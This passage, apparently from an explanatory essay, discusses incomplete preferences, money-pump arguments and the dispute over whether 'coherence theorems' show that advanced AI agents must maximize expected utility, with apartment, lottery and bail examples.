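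Thornley's rule also blocks this version. Someone who follows it won't take the village apartment at €20 extra after turning it down at €10 extra, or pay more for the city apartment after turning it down at the normal rent. After refusing the first offer, they can therefore end up only with one of the two apartments at the normal rent.

Gustafsson would object that an option the person can no longer have is a sunk cost and should be irrelevant. The case for completeness therefore depends on decision-tree separability, which Machina and McClennen also reject. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity and independence assume completeness, so someone who doubts that preferences must be complete can resist those arguments too. For continuity, Gustafsson offers only what he calls almost a money-pump argument.

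The rule is less helpful when offers come as a surprise. Suppose the person gives up the village apartment for the city one, and the city landlord then cancels the lease. If the only choices left are the village apartment for €10 more and having nowhere to live, both are worse than what the person gave up, and the rule forbids both. A designer would have to add an exception. A commenter on *Let's look for coherence theorems* raises a similar problem about someone who turns down a first suitor and then has to refuse all the others because they seem worse.

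The rule also requires transitive preferences, which people with incomplete preferences may not have. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) describes experimental choices that violate both completeness and transitivity. Most theories drop only one of these assumptions. Models that drop both are logically possible, but nobody had yet tested one against data.

### The dispute over coherence theorems

Thornley disputed a common argument in AI safety. Its first premise is that an agent that can't be described as maximizing expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy, which is worse than another in some way and better in none. The second premise is that advanced AI agents won't choose dominated strategies, and the conclusion is that they will maximize expected utility. Many writers say that "coherence theorems" prove the first premise.

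Thornley examined the theorems cited as proof that agents who don't maximize expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies, and found that none of them proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes its axioms and does not involve dominated strategies. The complete class theorem, a result from statistics, does show that undominated policies maximize expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

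In the comments on *There are no coherence theorems*, one critic offered a short theorem about an agent that has a price for every possible switch between states of the world. If no series of switches that ends where it started can take money from the agent, its preferences can't form a cycle. Thornley agreed that this is a theorem but replied that it rules out only cycles, which is much less than showing that the agent maximizes expected utility. The theorem also assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every pair of states. The critic accepted that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense but found the definition odd, and added that others had already questioned completeness. Another commenter compared the title to saying that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because nobody has proved the assumptions of Arrow's theorem.

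Much of this disagreement is about what to call a theorem. Thornley and the first critic agree on the main point, that avoiding dominated strategies doesn't by itself give an agent complete preferences.

*Let's look for coherence theorems* shows that, in games that can go on forever, some undominated strategies don't maximize expected utility for any choice of probabilities and utilities. In its counterexample, a player can refuse to play or pick any whole number. The player loses if the pick matches a hidden number and wins otherwise. Refusing isn't dominated, because any pick might lose. But refusing can't maximize expected utility. The probabilities of infinitely many numbers have to add up to 1, so some numbers are so unlikely to be the hidden one that picking them is better than refusing, however bad it is to lose.

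The example depends on having infinitely many numbers. With only 100 numbers, refusing would be best for someone who thought them equally likely and considered a loss more than 99 times as bad as a win is good. According to the post, the claim is true for single-turn games, but it is still an open question whether it is true for games with a fixed maximum number of turns.

Even where the claim is true, it doesn't give an agent complete preferences. An apartment hunter who moves to the city and stays there acts just like someone who prefers the city, and one who never moves acts just like someone who prefers the village. The same person could make one choice this year and the other next year without paying for nothing, and still have no ranking of the two apartments for a designer to copy.

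### How the description of outcomes matters

Preferences can also look cyclic because the description of the outcomes leaves something out. Koch and colleagues give an example with three lotteries, each of which pays one of three amounts with equal probability:

| Lottery | Possible payments |
|---|---|
| A | 2, 4 or 9 |
| B | 1, 6 or 8 |
| C | 3, 5 or 7 |

All three lotteries pay 5 on average. Suppose someone choosing between two of them, with independent draws, only wants to end up with the one that pays more. A pays more than B in five of the nine possible combinations, and the same is true of B against C and of C against A. This person therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which is a cycle if the lotteries are described only by what they pay.

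The cycle disappears if an outcome also includes what the rejected lottery would have paid. Getting 4 when the alternative would have paid 1 is then a different outcome from getting 4 when it would have paid 7. Choosing A over B therefore gives a different lottery from choosing A over C, so the three choices no longer contradict each other. Koch and colleagues prove that preferences of this kind can satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. They call the resulting utilities counterfactual utilities because they depend on what the rejected lottery would have paid.

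The fuller description can also remove the reason to pay for a swap. Suppose all three lotteries are available at once and the person scores their choice by how many of the other two pay less. Each lottery then has an expected score of 5/9 + 4/9 = 1, so swapping one for another doesn't improve the expected score.

As with regret in the Allais problem, there has to be some limit on redescribing outcomes. Otherwise, an agent that had just paid to keep route A could say that it valued "A after paying, when I could have had it for free" more than A. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference, and argues that it isn't rational to care about whether one could have had something for free.

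Koch and colleagues leave this to the person deciding, and they give two cases where the same numbers seem absurd in the first and reasonable in the second. In the first, someone playing Russian roulette chooses between a gun that leaves a 5/6 chance of surviving and one that leaves a 6/7 chance. Suppose a utility function gives 1 point if the player survives with the more dangerous gun when the safer one would have killed them, and half a point for the reverse. If the two guns' results are independent, the more dangerous gun scores 5/42 and the safer one 3/42, so by this function the player should pick the gun more likely to kill them.

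Now suppose a judge must either release someone before trial or set cash bail, which may mean detention. The chance that the person isn't arrested again is 5/6 after release and 6/7 with bail. Some judges might think that causing a new offense by detaining someone needlessly is worse than failing to prevent one by releasing them. The same utility function gives these judges a sensible reason to choose release. A designer who sees an agent apparently contradict itself should therefore check what its owner cares about before correcting the agent.
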